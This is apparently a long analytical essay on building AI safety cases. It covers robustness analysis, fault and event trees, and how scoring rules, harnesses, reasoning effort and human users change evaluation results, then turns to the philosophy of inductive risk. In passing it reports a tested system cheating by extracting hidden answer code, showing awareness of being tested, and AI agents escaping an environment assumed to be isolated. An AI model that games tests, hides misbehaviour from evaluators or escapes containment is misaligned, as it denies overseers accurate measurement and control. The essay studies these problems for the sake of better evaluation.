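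Levins summed up his method as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that models may agree on a result because they share an assumption, whether or not the result is true. Weisberg (2006), who defends relying on such agreement in *Robustness Analysis*, says Orzack and Sober consider it a non-empirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* makes a more limited criticism. A result that still holds when one false assumption is replaced does not depend on that assumption, but it may depend on another that all the models share.

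This criticism applies to safety cases. A developer might build separate risk models for lone amateurs, criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, and estimate fewer than 0.5 extra attacks with each. If all three models take their success rates from the same security exercises, their agreement is no evidence that the exercises resemble real targets. The developer would learn more by keeping one risk model and changing the exercises. Agreement is still useful because it suggests that the result does not depend on the features that differ between the models.

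More detail does not always make a model more realistic. Levins gives the example of a model where plants need nutrients. Replacing "nutrients" with zinc and magnesium makes the model more specific but implies that nitrogen and phosphorus do not matter. Similarly, a risk model in which attackers have "outside help" may be more realistic than one that lists search engines and textbooks but omits other AI systems.

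### When to stop adding detail

Decision theorists define the value of information as the amount by which learning something would improve a decision, on average. If nothing the developer could learn about a factor would change the decision, studying it has no value, which is the same result the decision-reversal test gives. If a finding could change the decision, the developer should spend no more on the study than the value of the information it would provide.

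Suppose, again with invented figures, that each successful attack does $10 million of damage, and that going a year without the system costs the public $5 million in lost benefits. Release then breaks even at 0.5 extra attacks a year. The developer thinks there is a 70% chance that people try once each and a 30% chance that they make three independent tries. The expected damage from release is

$10 million × (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.2) = $6.4 million.

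Holding back costs only $5 million, so without further information the developer should hold back. If the developer could first find out how often people try, it would release in the 70% case, at a cost of $4 million, and hold back in the 30% case, at a cost of $5 million. The average cost would be $4.3 million, so the information is worth $0.7 million a year. If the decision covers one year, even a study that settled the question of retries would not be worth doing if it cost more than this. A study of a factor that could only move the total from 0.40 to 0.44 is not worth paying for.

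The calculation needs probabilities and prices, which are hardest to estimate when uncertainty is greatest. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to such conditions and to harms that are hard to quantify. They mention robust decision making, an alternative from climate and disaster planning in which planners test each option against many plausible futures. In the example, full release stays within the limit if people try once and exceeds it if they try three times. A developer who cannot say which is more likely might look for an option that stays within the limit in both cases, such as release to a small group of vetted users. Ziosi and colleagues caution that whether these methods suit frontier AI is largely untested.

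### Factors nobody has thought of

The main objection to the decision-reversal test is that it covers only factors someone has thought of. A developer who never considered retries could vary every other input, find nothing that plausibly reversed the decision, and release the system. Gekker and colleagues concede that it is often not feasible to list every threat beforehand, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

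Safety engineers respond to this problem by mapping scenarios systematically. One of their tools is the event tree, which starts from an event and branches at each step into what could happen next. In the release example, the tree might start with a person using the system to attempt an attack. If the attempt fails, the next branch shows whether the person tries again. Drawing that branch exposes the assumption that each person tries only once and makes it easier to check. If one person in five tries again after each failure, and the tries are independent, people average 1.25 tries each, which is enough to reach the limit.

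A fault tree works backwards from a harm to its causes. An attack cuts off a city's power only if the attacker enters the power company's network and reaches the control system, and the operators fail to stop the attack in time. The attacker might enter with a stolen password, through a software flaw or with an insider's help. Analysts can then start by studying the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the harm. This tree would show that an evaluation limited to finding software flaws leaves two ways into the network untested.

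The nuclear industry combined the two kinds of tree in its Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The accident at Three Mile Island four years later involved a cascade of equipment failures and human errors. Touzet and colleagues write that such a scenario had been hard to predict with the older approach of checking a plant against a limited set of severe accidents, while the new methods were well suited to modelling it.

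Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, argue that a safety case is no substitute for this kind of mapping. They say that safety case writers look for the minimum evidence that would credibly show a system to be safe, whereas scenario builders trace in detail how it could cause harm. Safety cases also tend to replace untestable claims with testable ones, as the template by Goemans and colleagues does with its proxy tasks, so they no longer faithfully describe how an accident would unfold. Touzet and colleagues also cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that a compelling argument for safety can hide unexamined failures, and that its writers may unconsciously disregard contrary evidence.

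These are good reasons not to rely on a safety case alone, but they don't count against writing one. Touzet and colleagues suggest using scenario maps as evidence within a safety case, particularly for the claim that the developer has identified all the key hazards. The maps could also support the completeness claims in Goemans and colleagues' template. Defeaters help too, but because they are found by questioning the argument, reviewers may miss a danger the argument doesn't address.

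Scenario mapping makes missing factors less likely but does not rule them out, because a tree contains only the branches someone thought to draw. Engineers who map a reactor also have its blueprints, whereas AI developers have no complete account of their systems' internal logic. Touzet and colleagues accept that foreseeing every route to harm is very difficult for such a general-purpose technology, and recommend concentrating on the routes that contribute most to the risk. A map lets outside reviewers see which branches the developer considered and add missing ones. The developer can also reserve some of the margin for factors that nobody has identified. In the release example, a total of 0.44 would leave a reserve of 0.06. Nobody can tell from the model whether that is enough, and the chance that the model is wrong limits how small a risk anyone can credibly claim.

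## Factors whose omission has changed an evaluation's result

Evaluators have measured the effect of omitting some factors by running the same evaluation in two ways, or analysing the same results in two ways, and have published both answers. The differences are often large enough to reverse a decision. Most of these comparisons come from tests of general ability, such as programming or puzzles, so they show how much a score can change but are only weak evidence of how much a judgement of danger would change.

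### What counts as a success

The 50% time horizon is a common measure of an AI system's skill at software tasks. It is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026), a non-profit research organisation whose staff devised the measure, warns that it is not how long a system can work on its own.

In June, METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its testers caught the system cheating more often than any other public system they had run with the same agent software. They define cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how the testers treated the cheating attempts.

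| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which the tasks give reliable measurements.

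Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any system with a horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would need none under the standard rule but would need them under either of the others. A safety case that reported "11.3 hours" without stating the rule would omit the choice that determined whether the safeguards were required. The standard rule also assumes that the system would have failed if it had not cheated, which nobody observed.

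Whether to count cheating as failure depends on the risk model. If the danger is that a system could carry out long research projects by itself, an answer it got by cheating is no evidence that it can. If the danger is cyber attacks, finding hidden files and exploiting bugs is close to the skill being tested, so counting it as failure makes a dangerous system look safer.

METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, rather than on the time horizon. That was reasonable given that the main measurement had failed, but it makes the conclusion depend on the developer's own data. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although its review didn't change any of the post's conclusions.

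### The curve behind the number

Even with the scoring rule settled, a time horizon depends on the curve that analysts fit to the results. METR's testers use about 230 tasks, typically with eight attempts at each, and model the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>β</sup>)

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Until early March 2026 the fitting procedure mistakenly penalised large values of β, so the curves came out too shallow. Later that month METR (2026) reported that fixing this had lowered recent systems' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

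Other choices matter more, though none of them is a mistake. Reasonable alternatives to the standard curve lower the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%. The standard curve is highly sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When the analyst altered the data for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Removing those few failures made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line sooner.

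A few tasks can affect the result as much as the curve does. About 15% of the tasks are public, and for most systems leaving them out changes the 50% horizon by no more than 10%. Leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the system had done well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the analyst suspects that the drop simply reflects how few long tasks there are.

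The human times are uncertain too. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the length of the rest. According to the March analysis, four out of five such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Allowing for this noise might lower the horizons of the best systems by about 30%, but the analyst could not rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%.

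Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizon, so a developer who ignored them would have overstated the system's capability, which is the safer mistake in an inability argument. But the 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time, often rises, and some alternative curves double it. If an attacker gets only one chance and needs a reliable tool, the 80% horizon is the relevant one, and a developer who ignored the corrections would have understated the danger. The developer therefore cannot call the standard curve conservative without first saying which horizon the safety case uses.

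Reporting the uncertainty would have prevented many of these problems. The alternative estimates mostly fall within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in both directions from the choice of tasks alone. A safety case that required the whole interval to lie below the limit would usually have held after the corrections, whereas one that quoted only the central estimate could easily have failed.

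### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, tests AI models inside a harness, the software that passes them each game state and returns their moves. In September 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

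| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness but solved nearly everything with slightly different software, so a developer who tested it only with the Standard harness would have underestimated its ability. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so the developer could not have dismissed it as too expensive for attackers.

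OpenAI had found the same kind of effect in July with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and condensed conversations. Both settings are standard in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, so an inability argument based on the official harness would have described a weaker system than the one customers already had. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra point the same way.

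Comparing scores from different harnesses causes a different error. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, took the first figure from the Provider Adapter and the second from the Standard harness. The outlet had made this mistake itself. In a safety case, the same mistake could exaggerate the danger a new system adds over its predecessor, or hide it if the developer tested the old system with the better harness.

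Software also affected results in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test closer to real danger, which measures the biological risk of designs that AI models produce on a computer. Giving the models specialist tools and several rounds to use them raised the average risk score by 0.116, and the score rose for 13 of 15 models. The test does not separate the tools' contribution from the models'. This hardly matters for an inability argument, since an attacker would use both, but a developer deciding whether to restrict the tools or the model would need to know how much each contributes.

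### How much computation a test allows

The table of Astra's scores is also evidence about inference budget, the amount of computation a system may use while it works on a task. Changing the reasoning effort setting moved the score by 45 percentage points with the Standard harness, but by only about 3 with the Provider Adapter. Varying one factor at a time can hide such an effect. An evaluator who had used only the Provider Adapter, the better harness, would have wrongly dropped effort from the safety case's model.

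Testing only the two extremes would not have been enough either, although it was in Levins's example of natural selection. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% at no effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but only 17.5% at low effort. An evaluator who missed this result would not have understated the danger, because it was lower than both extremes, but in another test an intermediate setting could score higher than both.

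The cost of a run is a poor guide to its effort setting here. The run at maximum effort cost about $26,000, while the one at low effort cost about $38,000. A risk model that gives the attacker a fixed budget, such as the $1,000 in the template by Goemans and colleagues, therefore does not by itself determine which setting evaluators should test. However, these results come from one AI model on one set of games, so they are weak evidence of how effort affects a dangerous capability.

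### The person using the system

Benchmark scores leave out the user. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026) points out that it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks that together model the making of a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them had only the internet, while 77 also had the leading AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group a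 sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Anyone who based a safety case on benchmark scores alone would have expected a large difference. Heavy use of the AI models did not predict success in the one task where the researchers could test this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

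The result also doesn't prove that the AI models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI models got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

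In the invented release decision, the system also multiplied attackers' success rate by 1.4, and anything above 1.5 would have reversed the verdict. The real trial's interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes values on both sides of 1.5, so a developer could not have settled that decision with this trial, although it was large for the field.

The trial used AI models from mid-2025, and later work suggests that its result is out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. One task began with choosing the right materials and method on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials had requested the right ones. But many had requested several and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 started the hands-on step with a choice that could have worked. Twelve of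 them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step was as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original coding implied.

Those who chose correctly may also have been the more able participants, so 41% could overstate how well the average novice would do. Even so, Rodriguez and colleagues found that bad advice from the AI models was part of the reason participants failed, and that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A safety case that attributed the low success rates entirely to a lack of hands-on skill would have relied on a protection that better AI models partly remove.

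*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal on tasks done entirely at a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were using them badly. Only ten people attempted the written and multiple-choice problems, and participants knew whether they had AI help, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. But the gap between the two studies shows that an uplift estimate from one kind of task may not apply to another.

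Leaving out the user can produce an error in either direction. A benchmark can overstate what a novice will achieve with an AI model, while a trial with untrained users can understate what a practised user would achieve. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Newer trials have tested written plans rather than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by Amazon staff. People with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, some with an AI model and some with only public tools. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the AI model. Plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equivalent to an expert's instructions, but the researchers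 confirmed a material improvement over the public-tools plans only in the radiological domain. A developer who had judged the model's output without a comparison group would have credited it with help that people could get elsewhere.

The choice of comparison can change what a trial measures. Reflection compared an early version of its Beam model with a rival model, Kimi K3, in a small planning trial. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant, and even a reliable result would have shown only what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage, and there appear to be no published laboratory results for novices using 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, calls the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed.

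### Repeated attempts, recognised tests and leaky boundaries

METR's time horizon averages over a system's attempts, but an attacker may need only one success. On METR's fitted curve, Opus 4.6 succeeds 80% of the time at tasks of about 70 minutes, half the time at tasks of 12 hours, and 29% of the time at tasks of about 53 hours. Two independent tries with a 29% chance each give an even chance of at least one success, so a second try raises the task length at which Opus 4.6 has an even chance from 12 hours to about 53.

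This result comes from arithmetic, and nobody has observed it. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the curve has no data at 53 hours. The calculation also assumes that the two tries are independent. The March post includes one curve that allows attempts at the same task to succeed or fail together, but it does not examine how an attacker's chances grow with further tries. A safety case that reports an average success rate must still justify using that average for an attacker who can keep trying.

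A system that recognises it is being tested may also behave differently. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, but did not estimate how much this changed any score. METR took some comfort from how openly the system misbehaved, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. It would worry more about a later system that misbehaved less, since that system might have learned to avoid detection. METR does not think an ordinary pre-release evaluation could distinguish a system that behaves better from one that hides its misbehaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

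The system boundary can fail during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an environment the company had assumed was isolated. A safety case that covers only the period after release omits any harm that testing might cause, so before testing begins, the developer needs to complete a separate argument that the test environment will contain the system.

### Sizes and directions of the effects

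The figures below use different scales, so their sizes do not rank the factors by importance.

| Factor | Effect found | Error if omitted | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of cheating | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Either, depending on the risk | One system; the testers consider no figure robust |
| Statistical curve | 50% horizon down by up to 20% after one fix, and by up to 35% with other curves | Overstates the 50% horizon; often understates the 80% horizon | Detailed reanalysis of real results |
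| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in both directions | Either | Good for the uncertainty, but few long tasks |
| Harness | 62.7% against 99.9%; 13.3% against 38.3% | Understates capability | Direct comparisons, but only on puzzle games |
| Tools and repeated rounds | Risk score up by 0.116 | Understates capability | 15 AI models; computer designs only |
| Reasoning effort | 45 points with one harness, 3 with another | Usually understates capability | One AI model, one benchmark |
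| Human user | 4.16 times on computer tasks; about 1.4 times in the laboratory | Either | Controlled studies, but mid-2025 models and few completions in the laboratory |
| Number of attempts | No measured effect in these studies | Understates the danger | Arithmetic from a fitted curve |
| Awareness of the test | Observed, but no measured effect in these studies | Probably understates the danger | Testers' observations of one system |
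| Test environment assumed isolated | No measured effect | Understates the danger | One incident |

These studies also did not measure the effects of several other factors that risk models commonly list. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and blocked outside help, so their trial could not show how much difference it makes to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or find an accomplice. Gupta and colleagues asked participants to plan how to acquire materials, but not to acquire them. Motivation is even harder to measure, because volunteers can only play the part of an attacker. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra lists materials and motivation among the barriers to an attack and says that the end-to-end risk is really hard to test.

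## The argument that costlier errors demand stronger evidence

Some chance of error remains even when evaluators account carefully for software, users and repeated attempts, and somebody has to decide whether that chance is small enough. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether that decision should depend on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. They call this the problem of inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

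### The argument in four premises

Rudner (1953) gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses although no evidence ever completely verifies one. They therefore have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

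Applied to a safety case, the premises are:

1. To accept that a system is safe enough is to act on that claim, usually by releasing the system.
2. No evidence a developer could gather excludes error.
3. Releasing a dangerous system and holding back a safe one usually differ in cost.
4. Someone who has to risk one error or the other should take more care to avoid the costlier one.

It follows that how much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad each of the two errors would be. Few people dispute that evidence leaves room for error. The claim that accepting a conclusion means acting on it is more controversial in pure science, where a physicist can accept a law without acting on it, but a safety case exists to support a decision.

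Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), explains that with any given test, a stricter standard for detecting harm produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a laxer standard does the reverse. A developer who wants to reduce both errors needs a better test, and better tests cost money. In the 1990s, a two-year cancer study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

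People often trade off false positives against false negatives without noticing. A conventional significance test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time when an AI model gives no help. But the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time. A developer who released a system because a trial like this found "no significant difference" would be guarding much more strictly against false positives than against false negatives. That might suit a journal trying to avoid publishing false discoveries, but it's odd for a decision about dangerous capabilities.

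### Clifford's shipowner

The mathematician W. K. Clifford supplied a good test case in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows it has often needed repairs and doubts whether it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive. He talks himself out of his doubts by remembering how many voyages the ship has survived, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean with everyone aboard, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had. The owner would have been just as guilty, Clifford adds, if the ship had arrived.

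The shipowner deceived himself, which would be a fault even if the ship carried nothing of value. To see whether the stakes matter separately, suppose he honestly weighs the evidence of 30 safe voyages. If the voyages were alike and independent, he can be 95% confident only that the chance of sinking is below about 10% a voyage. That may well be enough for an unmanned barge of gravel, since an inspection could cost more than a tenth of the value of the barge and its load. With 300 emigrants aboard, the same evidence would not justify sailing without an inspection, because a 10% chance of sinking means 30 expected deaths.

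Clifford thought it wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence, however trivial the matter, because careless believing becomes a habit. His principle leaves open how much evidence is sufficient. Rudner argued that this depends on how serious a mistake would be, a conclusion Clifford did not draw himself.

The ship's record also has weaknesses that appear in AI evaluations. The ship made its 30 voyages when it was newer, just as test results describe an AI system before users add tools to it. The man who judged the evidence was also insured, so he did not bear the cost of being wrong.

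### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Many philosophers and scientists have resisted Rudner's conclusion because it conflicts with the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) proposed that scientists should keep such values out by reporting how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to decide what to do about it.

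His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus does not specify how the vaccine will be used. A physician deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence in it than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist only accepts or rejects the hypothesis, at least one of them may be badly served, and applying the child's standard to every use would be too strict for the monkeys. If the scientist instead reports a probability, the physician and the vet can each weigh it against the consequences of their own decision.

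Jeffrey's objection has less force against safety cases than against science in general. A safety case covers one stated use, so it resembles a ruling on the vaccine for children only. Jeffrey allows for this, saying that a scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use. His objection applies more directly to evaluators who test a system before anyone has settled how people will use it. They would do better to publish their measurements than to declare the system "safe".

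A few years later, Isaac Levi kept the idea that scientists accept hypotheses, but distinguished accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. In his view, someone who only wants to know the truth can apply the same degree of caution to every question, whatever the practical consequences. An evaluator could therefore accept that a system is unable to write malicious software, while the company's board declines to rely on that finding to release the system. But the evidence the board needs still depends on how much harm an error would do, and the board's decision is the one that a safety case has to support.

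*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a political reason for experts to keep their values out of their findings. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, but if experts build their own values into their findings, a handful of experts will set those goals instead. Because experts often cannot justify probabilities, Betz allows them to report a range of results, run several models, or make conditional statements such as "if these error rates are acceptable, the substance is safe" instead. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as an organisation that works this way. METR did something similar when it published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring its cheating.

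All three critics would change who weighs the consequences of error and when, but none of them denies that the person who releases the system, or sends the ship to sea, should weigh them.

### Choices that shape the probability

Rudner had anticipated the proposal that scientists should report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has to accept the hypothesis that it is 98%, and that this too could be a mistake. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that they might be fatal to it.

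Douglas makes the reply more concrete by examining what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Her examples come from research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a rat study that became central to dioxin regulation. Pathologists reclassified the study's liver slides in 1980 and 1990 and got different results each time. In 1990 seven experts could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they decided by majority vote.

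A pathologist who counts every borderline growth in the rat livers as harmless makes dioxins look safer and risks weak regulation, while counting them all as cancer risks imposing needless costs on industry. Hiding the doses from the pathologists, which would normally prevent them from favouring either result, could not fully work here because the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed other signs of poisoning, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

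The dioxin researchers also had to choose how to interpret their results. Rats on the lowest dose had no significant excess of cancer, which could mean that dioxins are harmless below some threshold, or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never reaches zero. The study was too small to show which was true, with only about 50 rats at each dose. If a dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, a group of 50 would contain no extra cases about 60% of the time. A regulator who sees only the final estimate cannot tell how much of it comes from the data and how much from the chosen interpretation.

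Scores on AI tests leave a similar gap. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one problem. Any broader conclusion requires further assumptions, and even the number of test items needed depends on the conclusion. An evaluator who turns a score on security exercises into a probability of serious harm has to choose those assumptions, and could set the probability too high or too low.

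Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg extended this reasoning to the building of models. Climate scientists develop their models over decades, and at each stage they decide which quantities matter most. A model tuned to reproduce global temperature may do worse on rainfall. When scientists later estimate a probability from such models, the estimate depends on those earlier priorities, and nobody can remove their influence. Similarly, if a developer has spent years refining tests for cyber attacks by amateurs and very little time on tests for attacks by insiders, its overall estimate of the risk will reflect that history.

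In *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, Parker (2014) objects that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values on these probabilities, though she doesn't think her objections wholly undermine his conclusion. A modeller may choose a component because the code is already available, and an AI evaluator may choose a harness because a colleague has installed it, without either choice expressing a view about what matters to society. Such choices can still cause harmful errors, however, and Douglas holds that scientists, like anyone else, are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes.

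Betz would advise the evaluators to report every reasonable alternative. This is good advice, but it has limits. Five choices with three reasonable options each produce 243 results, so somebody has to decide which to show the board. Evaluators also can't report the result of a test they never ran. Douglas adds that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so Betz's approach works only if experts can hedge their claims until the remaining chance of error is negligible. A claim hedged that thoroughly, such as "the system might or might not enable serious attacks", may be of little use to a board.

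*Making Uncertainties Explicit* sensibly argues that Jeffrey's arrangement is achievable where the choice of method adds little further uncertainty and nobody is likely to manipulate or misunderstand the report. An AI system's success rate on a fixed set of exercises, with fixed software and a fixed scoring rule, comes close to meeting these conditions. An estimate of the chance that its release would lead to a catastrophe does not, because the choice of method can change the estimate greatly and the company reporting it may have billions of dollars at stake. For such estimates, evaluators should disclose which choices they made and in which direction each one shifts the estimate. Rudner recommended much the same when he wrote that objectivity requires scientists to be precise about their value judgements.

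### Whether stakes affect what anyone knows

A related debate is about knowledge rather than acceptance. Jason Stanley, and Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, have argued that the stakes affect whether someone knows something. This is a more specific thesis than "pragmatic encroachment" as *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) uses the term, which covers cases where the practical features of a belief bear on whether someone ought to hold it.

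Stanley discusses a woman who remembers that her bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on paying in a cheque this Saturday, she knows that the bank will be open. If a large bill is due and her account is empty, Stanley holds that she doesn't know this, although her memory is just as good. Fantl and McGrath reach a similar view from the principle that whatever a person knows is certain enough to act on. On that principle, if the woman should not rely on the bank being open, she doesn't know that it will be.

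Their opponents, called purists, hold that what someone knows depends only on considerations that bear on truth. A purist can say that the woman knows the bank will be open but should check anyway because so much depends on it. Purists can therefore accept the whole argument from inductive risk, which concerns when to act.

A safety case does not have to settle this dispute. Suppose a director tells the board, "We know the system is safe, so we can release it." If Stanley is right, the director may no longer know this as the possible damage grows. If the purists are right, the director may still know it, but that isn't a sufficient reason for release. Either way, the board should ask for more evidence.

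### Three things that stakes might change

"Take more care when more is at stake" can mean at least three things. A decision-maker might lower their risk tolerance, the largest probability of harm they will accept. They might raise the evidential standard by requiring greater confidence that the probability is below that limit. Or they might require a more detailed model that includes more of the factors that could lead to harm.

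Suppose a developer tests how often a system's safeguards let a harmful request through. The tests are independent, and not one request gets through.

| Change | Largest acceptable chance per request | Confidence required | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 |
| Lower risk tolerance | 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |
| Higher evidential standard | 1 in 1,000 | 99% | About 4,600 |
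| More model detail | 1 in 1,000 | 95% | About 3,000 for each type of attacker |

The developer could change any of these without changing the others. More tests of the same kind would not reveal that a skilled attacker can get through where an amateur cannot, and separate tests with skilled attackers would not raise confidence from 95% to 99%.

Still, setting a much lower risk limit for a worse harm makes little sense without also requiring stronger evidence that the system meets that limit. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm per request, and the developer is 95% sure the system is below it but thinks the chance is about 1 in 10 if not. The second possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 200, which is five times the limit. The developer would have to be 99% sure just to bring that contribution down to 1 in 1,000.

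The philosophers' arguments support these changes to different degrees. Jeffrey and Rudner would both accept a lower risk tolerance for worse harms, since both think whoever acts should weigh the consequences. Rudner's comparison of a drug with belt buckles directly supports a higher evidential standard. Douglas, Biddle and Winsberg show that the choice of model involves judgements about which errors matter, but this doesn't mean a more serious error requires a more detailed model. A simple model with pessimistic assumptions might protect people better.

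### The cost of delay

Gathering more evidence takes time, and people may die while they wait for a useful system. An AI system that could speed up the search for a drug does no good while the developer is still testing it.

This is a good objection to anyone who demands more evidence whenever a disaster is conceivable, but not to the argument from inductive risk, which takes both errors into account. Douglas considers it implausible to care only about public health or only about the cost to industry. The balance between the two errors can shift, as in Jeffrey's vaccine example. In a year with few cases of polio, a physician can reject a doubtful batch without much harm. In an epidemic, rejecting a good batch leaves children unprotected, so the physician may be right to accept weaker evidence that a batch is safe.

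It is also easy to overstate the harm of holding a system back. A developer seldom has to choose between releasing a system today and never releasing it. If one more month of tests could reveal a serious danger, the relevant loss is a month of the system's benefits. Some of that loss may be permanent, since the system might have saved people who die in that month, but it is usually much smaller than the total benefit that advocates of release often cite.

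### Who sets the costs

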